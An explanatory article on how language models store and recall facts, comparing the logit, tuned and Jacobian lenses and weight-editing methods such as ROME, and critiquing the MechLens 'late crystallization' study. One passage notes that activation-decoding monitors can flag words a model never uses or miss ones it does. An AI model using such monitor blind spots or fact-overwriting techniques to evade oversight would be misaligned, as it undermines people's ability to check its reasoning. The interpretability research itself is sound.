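# Reading and overwriting a stored fact in a language model: the logit lens and causal edits

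## How a language model recalls a fact, and two tests of it

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. Given "The capital of France is", any competent model ranks "Paris" first. The model learned this fact during training, which adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions came out right. Something in those weights now makes "Paris" follow from "France" and "capital". Researchers study such facts in two main ways. They use a tool called the logit lens to decode the model's intermediate results into words and find where "Paris" appears. They also make causal edits, changing an intermediate result or the weights themselves to see whether the answer changes. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same place in the same model, and knowing how the model gets from "France" to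 "Paris" helps explain why.

### Tokens, layers and the grid of cells

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" takes five tokens, while a name like "Michael Jordan" takes two and a rare surname may take four or five. A token can draw on the tokens before it but not after it, so two positions matter most. The subject token is the last token of the entity's name ("France" in the first example), which has the whole name available to it. The final token is the last token of the prompt ("is"), where the model predicts the answer.

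Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model takes from a table of embeddings. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer makes two additions to each of them. The first comes from attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and is the only part of the model that does so. It works through a number of parallel units, or heads, each with its own weights. The second comes from an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), which handles one token at a time. The block compares the token's vector with thousands of patterns in one weight matrix and, for each pattern that matches, adds a corresponding vector from a second matrix. For token *i* at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, the whole operation is

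x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x is the token's vector, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP block adds.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added since. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information through it. Whatever one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, which is partly why it is reasonable to look for words in the stream at a middle layer.

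Recording every token's vector after every layer gives a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes an interactive viewer for such grids and calls each entry a cell. Its test model, Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B-it, has 34 layers, so the five words of the France prompt fill 170 cells, each holding a vector of 2,560 numbers. The cell at "France" after layer 10 depends only on lower cells at "The", "capital", "of" and "France". Likewise, changing that cell can affect only higher cells in its own column or in columns to its right. At the top of the last column, the model rescales the vector one final time (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary.

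### What the weights hold and what a cell holds

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Some papers use "attribute" instead of "object". This form lets experimenters vary one part of a fact while holding the others fixed. It doesn't imply that a model stores a list of triples.

A fact can be "in" a model in two senses. It can be in the weights, which are the same for every prompt and exist even when the model is idle. They dispose the model to output "Paris" when a prompt contains "France" and asks for the capital. A fact can also be in a cell, which exists only for one run on one prompt and may or may not carry something that decodes to "Paris". Overwriting the "France" cell during a run doesn't change the weights, so running the same prompt again without the edit gives "Paris".

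### The three-stage account

Most later work on recall starts from the account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

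In their account of the France prompt, MLP blocks in the early layers enrich the cell at "France" with many things associated with the country, including its capital. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves from the other words to the final token, "is". In the upper layers, attention at the final token uses that relation as a query, extracts "Paris" from the enriched subject and adds it to the final token's cell.

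Geva and colleagues tested the order of events causally. They blocked the final token's attention to chosen positions over a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). They then moved the window up the model and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words lowered it by 35–45%, and this drop came at earlier layers, so the relation arrives first and the subject's information second. They used a window because information that can't cross at one layer may cross at the next. The method still can't rule out that some information had already crossed at earlier layers.

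The evidence for enrichment comes mostly from decoding. Researchers decoded the subject token's hidden state as if it came from the model's last layer and took the 50 top-scoring words. They then measured the attributes rate, the share of those words that also occurred among the less common words of Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". The attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly half, well above the rate at other positions. Zeroing the output of early MLP blocks, ten layers at a time, cut the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

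Extraction is the least settled part of the account. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top word in attention's addition to the final token in at least one layer. For MLP blocks, the figure was 31.3%. So attention does most of the extraction, but roughly a third of the prompts don't show this pattern at all. Geva and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that the answer ranked on average about 1,000th out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 in the subject's own cell at the moment of extraction. Someone who decoded only that cell would often have missed the word that attention was about to extract from it. This may be partly because the cell didn't hold the whole association. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head themselves mapped a token of the subject's name to the answer.

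### How well the account has held up

The three stages are best treated as a working hypothesis from 2023. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) supports them with a study of how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports some 1,500 athletes play. The study found much the same stages, after an initial step in which the first two attention layers gather the pieces of the athlete's name on its last token. MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 then turn the name into a representation of the sport, and a small set of later attention heads carries it to the final token. The middle step depended only on the name, whatever words came before it. If countries behave like athletes, the cell at "France" picks up "Paris" even in a sentence about cheese. But Nanda and colleagues couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer.

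Later work has complicated this account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as standard, but notes findings that several mechanisms add up to produce an answer. The balance between attention and MLP blocks also seems to depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP blocks play a key role in storing facts in GPT-based models, whereas in models based on Alibaba's Qwen the associations lie more in attention.

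The strongest challenge is to the idea that a fact is stored in one place. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts it had answered correctly. They first copied the subject's cells from one layer unchanged into all higher layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the correct answer. On average this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen, which fits early enrichment well.

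Hochman and colleagues then tested which of the layers up to that point were needed for the answer. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they let only a few chosen layers process Merkel and gave the layers in between the corresponding cells from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary. Most facts needed several layers, and the layers in the minimal set were not all adjacent in 33.1% of cases in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen. For about four facts in five, a second, deeper set of layers was also enough. When the upper layers received the finished subject representation but all the layers below had the other person's cells, LLaMA lost the answer 44.5% of the time. This suggests that later tokens had also been using earlier versions of the subject representation.

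They conclude that the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". They caution, however, that the backup routes appear under intervention, and that it isn't clear whether an undisturbed model ever uses them.

Researchers also disagree about what MLP blocks do. On the usual view, they work as a key-value memory, in which the key is a pattern that fits "France" and the value is the vector the block adds. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects and attributes. They found that each subject's embedding contained its attributes, superimposed on one another, and the MLP block only selected the one that the relation called for. When they gave the subjects new embeddings suited to a new set of pairings and left the MLP block frozen, the model recalled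 the new pairings without further training, which it couldn't have done if the block had stored the old ones.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to full-sized models. Geva and colleagues decoded the averaged embeddings of a subject's tokens and got an attributes rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, far below the rate in higher layers. This is only weak evidence against embeddings holding most of the knowledge in those two models, because decoding a vector into words is least reliable in the earliest layers.

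### Readable and editable

The first test is to decode a cell with a lens, which is any procedure that turns a cell into a ranking of words. The logit lens does this with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. A word is *readable* in a cell if a lens ranks it at or near the top. There is no fixed threshold for "near", and a looser one will make a word readable at an earlier layer, so a claim about readability must state its threshold.

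The second test is to change part of the model and see what it answers. A fact is *editable* at a place, whether a cell or a set of weights, if a targeted change there makes the model give the intended new answer. Losing the old answer is not enough, because enough damage to the "France" cell will stop almost any model from answering "Paris", which shows little more than that the cell had some effect. Damage is much less likely to produce a chosen answer, such as "Tokyo", by accident. Zahedi and colleagues check for such accidents with control edits that change a cell by the same amount in a random direction.

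A model may not use a word that can be read from its activations, and it may use one that can't be read, like the answers that ranked around 1,000th in GPT-2's subject cells. This matters for safety work at Anthropic because a monitor that decoded activations into words could flag a word that the model never uses or miss one that it does. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent there to improve and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's internal activations directly.

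### Three ways to change a capital

Suppose a researcher edits a model and it now completes "The capital of France is" with "Tokyo". This could have happened in three different ways.

The researcher may have *pushed the output* by adding a vector that stands for "Tokyo" to the cell at the final token. This leaves the cell at "France" unchanged, and "Paris" may still be in it. The push need not involve any knowledge about capitals, and in principle the same method could produce an unrelated word such as "banana". A successful push shows that the final token's cell controls the next word, but we learn very little from it about how the model came to predict "Paris".

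The researcher may instead have *swapped the country*, replacing "France" with "Japan" in the cell at the subject token. The layers above then look up Japan's capital in the ordinary way. We learn more from this edit because it doesn't include "Tokyo", so the model has to supply it using an association already in its weights. But the model has correctly recalled a different fact, (Japan, capital, Tokyo), and the stored fact (France, capital, Paris) is unchanged.

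The third possibility is a *weight edit*, a lasting change to the parameters meant to replace the stored association. It is the only one of the three that overwrites the fact. The change should hold in every later run and for other wordings of the question, and it should leave France's other properties alone. Asking about the currency is a good way to tell a weight edit from a country swap. After a clean weight edit, "The currency of France is" should still give the euro, but after a swap that works for other relations too, it should give the yen.

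"Overwrites" may be too strong a word for what a weight edit does to a stored fact. In a comment on *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda argues that ROME, the best-known weight-edit method, inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones" and perhaps suppresses the old ones as well. He says a method that optimises for the new answer can't distinguish replacing the old fact from adding a second fact, in another layer, that cancels it.

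## How the logit lens and its successors turn a hidden state into words

The logit lens applies the last step of a run to a cell lower down, as if the layers above it weren't there. For a cell h and an unembedding matrix W_U,

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities adding up to one. The method needs no training, which is much of its appeal.

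### A toy readout

Suppose cells hold only two numbers, the vocabulary has three words, and there is no normalisation. The unembedding matrix has one row per word, with (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (0.7, 0.7) for "city". The logit lens scores a word by multiplying each number in the cell by the matching number in the word's row and adding the results.

A middle-layer cell of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 for "Paris", 0.5 for "London" and 0.7 for "city". After the softmax, "city" leads with about 38%, and the two names have 31% each. In a late layer, the cell is (2, 0.2) and the scores are 2, 0.2 and 1.54, so "Paris" leads with about 56%. Reading up the column, one would see the top guess change from the general word "city" to the specific name "Paris".

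It isn't obvious that a real middle layer should decode this neatly, because training fits the unembedding matrix only to cells from the last layer. The case for trying rests on the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, the last cell in a column is

h_final = h_ℓ + (everything that the layers above ℓ add)

and the logit lens sets the bracket to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it in this way. If the bracket is small, or mostly pushes the cell further in a direction it already has, the reading will be close to the model's real output.

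The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) gives two reasons to expect this in *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens. A layer can easily learn to leave a cell nearly unchanged, so a model tends to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer unless there is some reason to switch. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

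Belrose and colleagues later checked whether each layer's addition pointed in a direction that would improve the model's prediction. In the 32-layer model Pythia 6.9B, it did at least 95% of the time at every layer. The alignment was weak (a cosine of at most 0.05, where 1 is perfect), though far stronger than chance. Skipping any single layer except the first also hardly reduced accuracy. Both results fit the idea that the layers refine one running guess, which the logit lens depends on.

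### What the lens showed in GPT-2, and where it broke

In the largest GPT-2 model, nostalgebraist found that very early cells sometimes decoded to nonsense. Higher cells gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, that gradually improved. Given the text "GPT-3, an aut", the lens first completed the last word as "autoreceptor" and, in later layers, as "autoregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final answer was usually among the top candidates, even if it did not yet rank first.

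Some answers appeared much later. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low at that position until the last layers. The model had evidently kept the word somewhere, since it later copied it.

The post also described how the method could fail altogether. In the toy model, suppose the remaining layers turn every cell a quarter-turn clockwise, so that (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). For the cell (0, 1), the logit lens ranks "London" first, with about 47%, and "Paris" last, with 17%, but the model will output "Paris". The rotation loses no information, so the lens fails only because it decodes the cell in the wrong coordinates.

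In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and the small OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. Getting "France" at the position of "France" would tell us very little about whether the model had retrieved the country's capital.

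Even where the lens seemed to work, it was biased towards some words. Averaged over a large body of text, a lens should give each word about as much probability as the model does. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Between two Pythia models of very different sizes, it was only 0.0068 bits. A word can therefore rank high in a cell of the GPT-Neo results partly because the lens gives it too much probability everywhere.

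### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to put a small trained map in front of the logit lens, one for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ replaces the zero in the bracket above with a learned constant, because the average contribution of later layers may be far from zero. The matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ to those of the last layer. In the rotation example, training would set A_ℓ to the quarter-turn, and the lens would correctly give "Paris".

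Training the map involves running ordinary text through the model with its weights frozen, and adjusting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution. This uses no human labels, so the lens can't learn facts that the model's output doesn't reflect. Training a full set of maps takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In a causal test, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the lens's output, erased them one by one at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, and measured how each erasure changed the outputs of the lens and the model. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that was influential in the lens was also influential in the model.

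The objection is that a map trained to match the final output is rewarded for guessing that output early, whether or not the hidden state contains it yet. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their prompts required the model to work out "Mars", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" at every layer they sampled from 38% of the way up the model. At some layers "Mars" appeared lower in the lens's rankings, below guesses at the output.

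The tuned lens therefore works well for finding how early the answer becomes predictable from a cell, but it doesn't reliably show what the cell holds at that point. This difference matters a great deal for a two-step fact.

### The Jacobian lens, step by step

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). They measure how the output responds when a cell changes slightly, instead of fitting a map that predicts the output.

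Take the cell at token *t* after layer ℓ and nudge it by a tiny amount. The nudge passes through the layers above and shifts the last-layer cell at *t*. Attention may also carry it to later tokens, so it can shift the last-layer cell at any token *t′* from *t* onwards. For a small enough nudge, the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives describes it:

∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

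This matrix is the Jacobian. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number of the final cell changes as the *j*th number of the lower cell changes. Each cell in Gemma-3-4B holds 2,560 numbers, so the matrix has about 6.6 million entries.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the cell's general tendency to make the model produce some word, and the particular use to which this prompt puts it. Gurnee and colleagues keep the first by averaging over every starting token *t*, every affected token *t′* ≥ *t*, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data:

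J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one fixed matrix per layer. The lens applies it to the cell before the usual final steps:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

With J_ℓ set to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Where *t′* = *t*, differentiating the earlier sum, "h_ℓ plus everything added later", gives the identity plus the derivative of the later additions. The logit lens leaves out that derivative, along with all effects on later tokens. In the rotation example, the Jacobian is the quarter-turn for every cell, so the J-lens turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and gives "Paris".

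The J-lens and the tuned lens have agreed so far, but they give different words in another toy model. Let a cell's first number stand for "France" and its second for "Paris", and suppose the layers above add 3 to the second number whenever the first exceeds one half. In the training text, the lower cell is always (0, 0) or (1, 0). The tuned lens learns to turn (1, 0) into (1, 3), as the model does, and gives "Paris". Nudging the first number from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change how much the layers add to the second, because both values are above one half. The Jacobian therefore maps (1, 0) to itself, and the J-lens gives "France", which is what the cell contains.

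*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, gives roughly this explanation. A tiny nudge does not set off the further lookups that a model performs when a concept is strongly present. Real layers respond more smoothly than a threshold, so the J-lens should skip ahead less, but not avoid the problem entirely.

### What the averaging does

Including later tokens matters as much as using the derivative. According to the review, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token score only slightly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. The review gives the example of the cell at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", where "basketball" is unlikely to be the very next word but may well come up soon. The same is true of "Paris" at the subject token "France", so the J-lens is in principle better suited than the logit lens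 to reading a fact at its subject.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the strongest Jacobians link a token to itself or involve a few particular positions in the text. It treats the rest as noise and proposes building the lens from only the strongest token pairs.

The averaging is also the weakest point in the theory. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian describes a function only near one point, and that an average of many Jacobians may not behave like any of them. In an extreme version of the toy model, the upper layers would turn cells clockwise on half of all prompts and anticlockwise on the other half. The average would then be a matrix of zeros, and the lens would read nothing from any prompt.

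Using the exact Jacobian at each point isn't a simple fix for this. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tried it on Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models, and suggests that the details of each context probably add noise to the reading. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compromises by sorting each layer's cells into eight clusters and averaging within each one.

In practice, estimating the average takes few prompts. With as few as ten, Gurnee and colleagues' lens recovered intermediate concepts better than both older lenses, and the outside reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts.

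### The three lenses at early and late layers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each prompt chosen so that the model should compute a known intermediate word without outputting it. They counted how often each lens ranked that word near the top at any layer, using a range of cut-offs. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and large on other sets, such as rhyming and arithmetic. The tuned lens did worst, and on two sets it recovered almost none of the words.

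The results varied greatly with depth in the model. The table shows them for Sonnet 4.5, with depth given as a percentage of the way from the first layer to the last.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Little that depends on the input | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly fragments | The eventual output | Begins to show intermediate words |
| 62–92% | Intermediate words, increasingly like the J-lens | The eventual output | Intermediate words |
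| Last few layers | The next word | The next word | The next word |

On the Mars prompt, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, found a similar gap when it ran both lenses on a smaller open model, Gemma-3-4B, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, whereas "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that two researchers using different lenses could place the first appearance of the same word several layers apart.

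The early layers are difficult for all three. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens's top guesses in those layers came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. This is probably because most of the vocabulary lies outside that thousand, so the guesses look close to random.

The tuned lens seems to do better at these depths, but Gurnee and colleagues traced its advantage in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 to the constant b_ℓ. When they removed it, the tuned lens's readings became almost identical to the logit lens's. The constant is the same for every cell, so it carries no information about any particular one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also tested for this kind of bias but concluded that early tuned-lens readings do reflect information in the cells. These findings are hard to reconcile, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on early tuned-lens readings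 until someone explains the difference.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium. The test scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's own next word, and the J-lens scored lower at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. A check on the code, setting J to the identity, reproduced the logit lens exactly.

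This contradicts the original paper less than the title suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens was the best predictor of the next word at every depth in Sonnet 4.5, and the J-lens the worst. They see this as a strength of the J-lens because they want a lens that shows intermediate steps. But on GPT-2 the J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens later, which is harder to explain because the J-lens is built to include effects on later tokens. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't look for intermediate words. So the J-lens has a clear advantage at finding unstated intermediate words in large recent models, but it may not have one in a small, old model.

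The GPT-2 test also showed that rank can be a misleading measure of readability. Both lenses share a constant term that favours frequent words, so a lens can score well by listing commas and spaces. Subtracting that term worsened the median rank of the correct word in the logit lens's lowest-layer readings from 43 to 910.

### What a reading leaves open

Later layers may overwrite a word that the logit lens reads from a hidden state before it affects anything, as *PatchLens* (2026) warns. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore applies the lens only to the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of what can be decoded, drawing no causal conclusions.

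The J-lens has this problem too. It is built from causal effects, but those are averages over a thousand unrelated prompts, so a cell can line up with the direction for "Paris" on a prompt where nothing downstream uses it. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the cell and see what the model does, and they can make the change with the J-lens's own word directions.

A hidden state may also contain a word that a lens can't read. If a word has no entry of its own in the vocabulary, the lens can show only a piece of it. When the unstated step was "photosynthesis", the J-lens showed "phot" at best. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that handles about 12,700 whole words, though it sometimes skips ahead as the tuned lens does.

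A more general problem is that the J-lens can fail to produce meaningful words in early layers. When Zahedi and colleagues applied it to certain cells in Gemma-3-4B-it, they got only formatting tokens, such as closing HTML tags, up to layer 12. One of the words they were looking for, "comfortable", first entered the top five at layer 23 of 34. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the lack of readable output in the lowest third of layers reflects the model itself or a failure of the lens. The lens must often be at fault when the input word, at least, is missing from its output. The first cell above "France" holds little except the identity of that token, and the model couldn't go on to answer "Paris" without that information.

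*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows how using the wrong coordinates can hide a real relationship. Oskin tested whether what one component in the middle of a model writes matches what a later component responds to. When Oskin decoded the first through the unembedding matrix and the second in its own layer's coordinates, the correlation was −0.02. With both in the later component's coordinates, the correlation for the same pairs was +0.28.

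## Observation: the layer at which the answer becomes readable

A researcher can use a lens to follow one word through the layers at a single token position and note where it becomes readable. For a fact, most studies follow the answer at the final token. The crystallization layer is the first layer at which the answer passes a stated rank threshold.

Recent studies give widely different results for the layer at which the answer becomes readable. In one study of the 32-layer model Pythia-6.9B, one-word answers become readable near the middle layer on average. In another study of the same model, 93% of correct answers never enter the top ten predictions before the last layer. Most of the difference seems to come from how the two studies define the layer and which answers they include.

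### One run, several crystallization layers

Suppose a ten-layer model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the logit lens ranks "Paris" like this in the cells above "is":

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "Paris" | 8,000 | 2,500 | 400 | 70 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The layer at which "Paris" becomes readable depends on the criterion. The word enters the top 100 at layer 4 and the top ten at layer 5, and it reaches first place at layer 6. It drops to 15th at layer 7, then stays in the top ten from layer 8 onward and in first place from layer 9 onward.

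*CoRect* (2026), a study of conflicts between a prompt's text and a model's memory, tracked the correct answer in 500 cases. In 282 of them, the answer ranked first at some layer but later lost that rank. This happened in the later layers in 154 cases and only at the last step in the other 128. A rule that records the first crossing would count all 282 as crystallized, although the model output something else.

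The layer at which the answer becomes readable also depends on which words it is ranked against. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks only the four options of a multiple-choice question, so an option can come first while thousands of other words score higher. The layer also depends on the lens. Zahedi and colleagues found that a US city's state first appeared among the top five words at the city's name at a median of layer 7 with the J-lens and layer 22 with the logit lens.

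Researchers also have to decide how to count tokens that never pass the threshold. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the tuned lens to about 200,000 tokens of text in a 12-layer model and recorded the first layer at which the correct next token ranked first. For 3% of tokens this was the last layer, and for 53% it never happened. The study lists the 53% separately. If it had assigned them to the last layer, that layer's share would have risen from 3% to 56%, and the model would have appeared to settle most of its predictions there.

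### MechLens and "late crystallization"

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, does assign them to the last layer. Gao argues that factual knowledge doesn't build up gradually but appears abruptly at the end of the model, and calls this late crystallization. The measure is the Factual Emergence Point (FEP):

FEP = the lowest layer at which the logit lens ranks the answer's first token in the top ten, or the final layer if there is none

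The test questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to draw false but plausible answers from models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 702 of the 817 correct answers (85.9%) were outside the top ten at every intermediate layer, and the mean FEP was 27.3. The share ranged from about 27% in Mistral-7B to 93% in Pythia-6.9B, and was 78% in a larger Qwen model with 48 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, 65% of the correct answers were outside even the top 100 at every intermediate layer, and none of the 817 ranked first before the final layer.

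Gao ran several checks. A tuned lens gave almost the same share for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.7%. The share rose to 98.2% on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It fell to 0.5% when the task was labelling the sentiment of film reviews, which involves no facts to recall.

The layer at which answers emerged also varied by question category. Answers about logical falsehoods emerged at layer 22.1 on average, while every answer about history, psychology or weather had an FEP of exactly 28. Gao interprets this as a spectrum from knowledge a model can compute, which emerges earlier, to knowledge it has to retrieve from memory.

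### Late, absent or worded differently

Gao followed the correct answer to every question, whether or not the model gave it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the highest probability to the correct option on only 22% of the 817 questions, or about 181. Even if the answers to all 181 were among the 702 "late" answers, the other 521 belonged to questions that the model got wrong. Some of those answers may have entered the top ten at the last layer, and others may never have entered it, but the FEP is 28 in both cases.

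Wording causes a second problem, because TruthfulQA's answers are often whole sentences and the FEP depends only on the first token. Suppose a question asks what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds, and the listed answer begins "The seeds". The measurement then tracks only the token "The". An output of "Nothing happens" would be correct but would count as late.

Gao defends using the first token as a lower bound, because later tokens might emerge at even later layers. In 100 items, the later tokens had FEPs within half a layer of the first token's on average. By contrast, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that when Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token surfaced at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict, as "New" does for "York". MechLens may lack this pattern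 because many of its answers were never the ones the model was going to give.

A small pilot supports the same conclusion. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained further to respond to requests, the late share fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. That training probably changes how a model phrases its answers much more than which facts it holds.

The checks don't remove these doubts. On the sentiment task, Pythia and Gemma came out as 100% late, and Gao excludes them because they can't do the task without worked examples. That is sensible, but the same concern applies to the main result, because a model that can't answer a question will look late. Pythia and Gemma also have the two highest late shares on TruthfulQA.

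Qwen's 0.5% on sentiment is also less informative than it seems, because the answer is always one of two labels. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that models move the valid options into the top ranks in the first half of their layers and choose between them later. The Pythia model it tested favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, regardless of the review. A label can therefore reach the top ten before the model has classified the review. The study also found that the letters A to D rose early on MMLU when the prompt included four worked examples, so Gao's 98.2% may reflect the prompt format more than memorised knowledge.

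The tuned-lens check is weaker than it looks, because the two lenses classify about the same number of answers as early, but almost entirely different ones. They gave the same FEP for 74.9% of items, so at most 74.9% can have been late under both. Therefore, at least 11% of items were late under the logit lens and early under the tuned lens, and no more than about 3% were early under both.

The two lenses also put the early answers at very different depths. Gao's averages imply a mean of about layer 23 under the logit lens and about layer 8 under the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that tuned-lens readings of the lowest layers are mostly very common words, so some of the tuned lens's early answers may simply be cases where the sentence starts with "The". A tuned lens also imitates the model's output, so it would probably miss an answer that the model wasn't going to give.

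The same objection applies to the contrast between computable and memorised answers. Answers to logic questions often start with "Yes" or "No", which are likely candidates after almost any question. Every history answer had an FEP of exactly 28, which the scoring rule would also produce if none of those answers ever appeared.

### Does crystallization predict which intervention works?

Gao claims that the late share shows which of two methods is better for making a model more truthful. DoLa compares the final layer's word probabilities with an earlier layer's and favours words whose probability rose. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) shifts the hidden states by their average difference between truthful and untruthful prompts. Gao proposes using CAA when the late share is below roughly 80% and DoLa when it is above. The last three columns show accuracy on TruthfulQA.

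| Model | Late on TruthfulQA | Late on sentiment | No intervention | DoLa | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 0.5% | 22.2% | 27.8% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 49.5% | 19.0% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 2.0% | 20.4% | 22.8% | 27.1% |

Only three models have intervention results, and only one of them, Qwen, is above the threshold. DoLa's lead over CAA on Qwen isn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). DoLa trails CAA by more on Llama than on Mistral, although Llama's late share is far higher. This contradicts Gao's claim that DoLa's performance relative to CAA rises monotonically with the late share.

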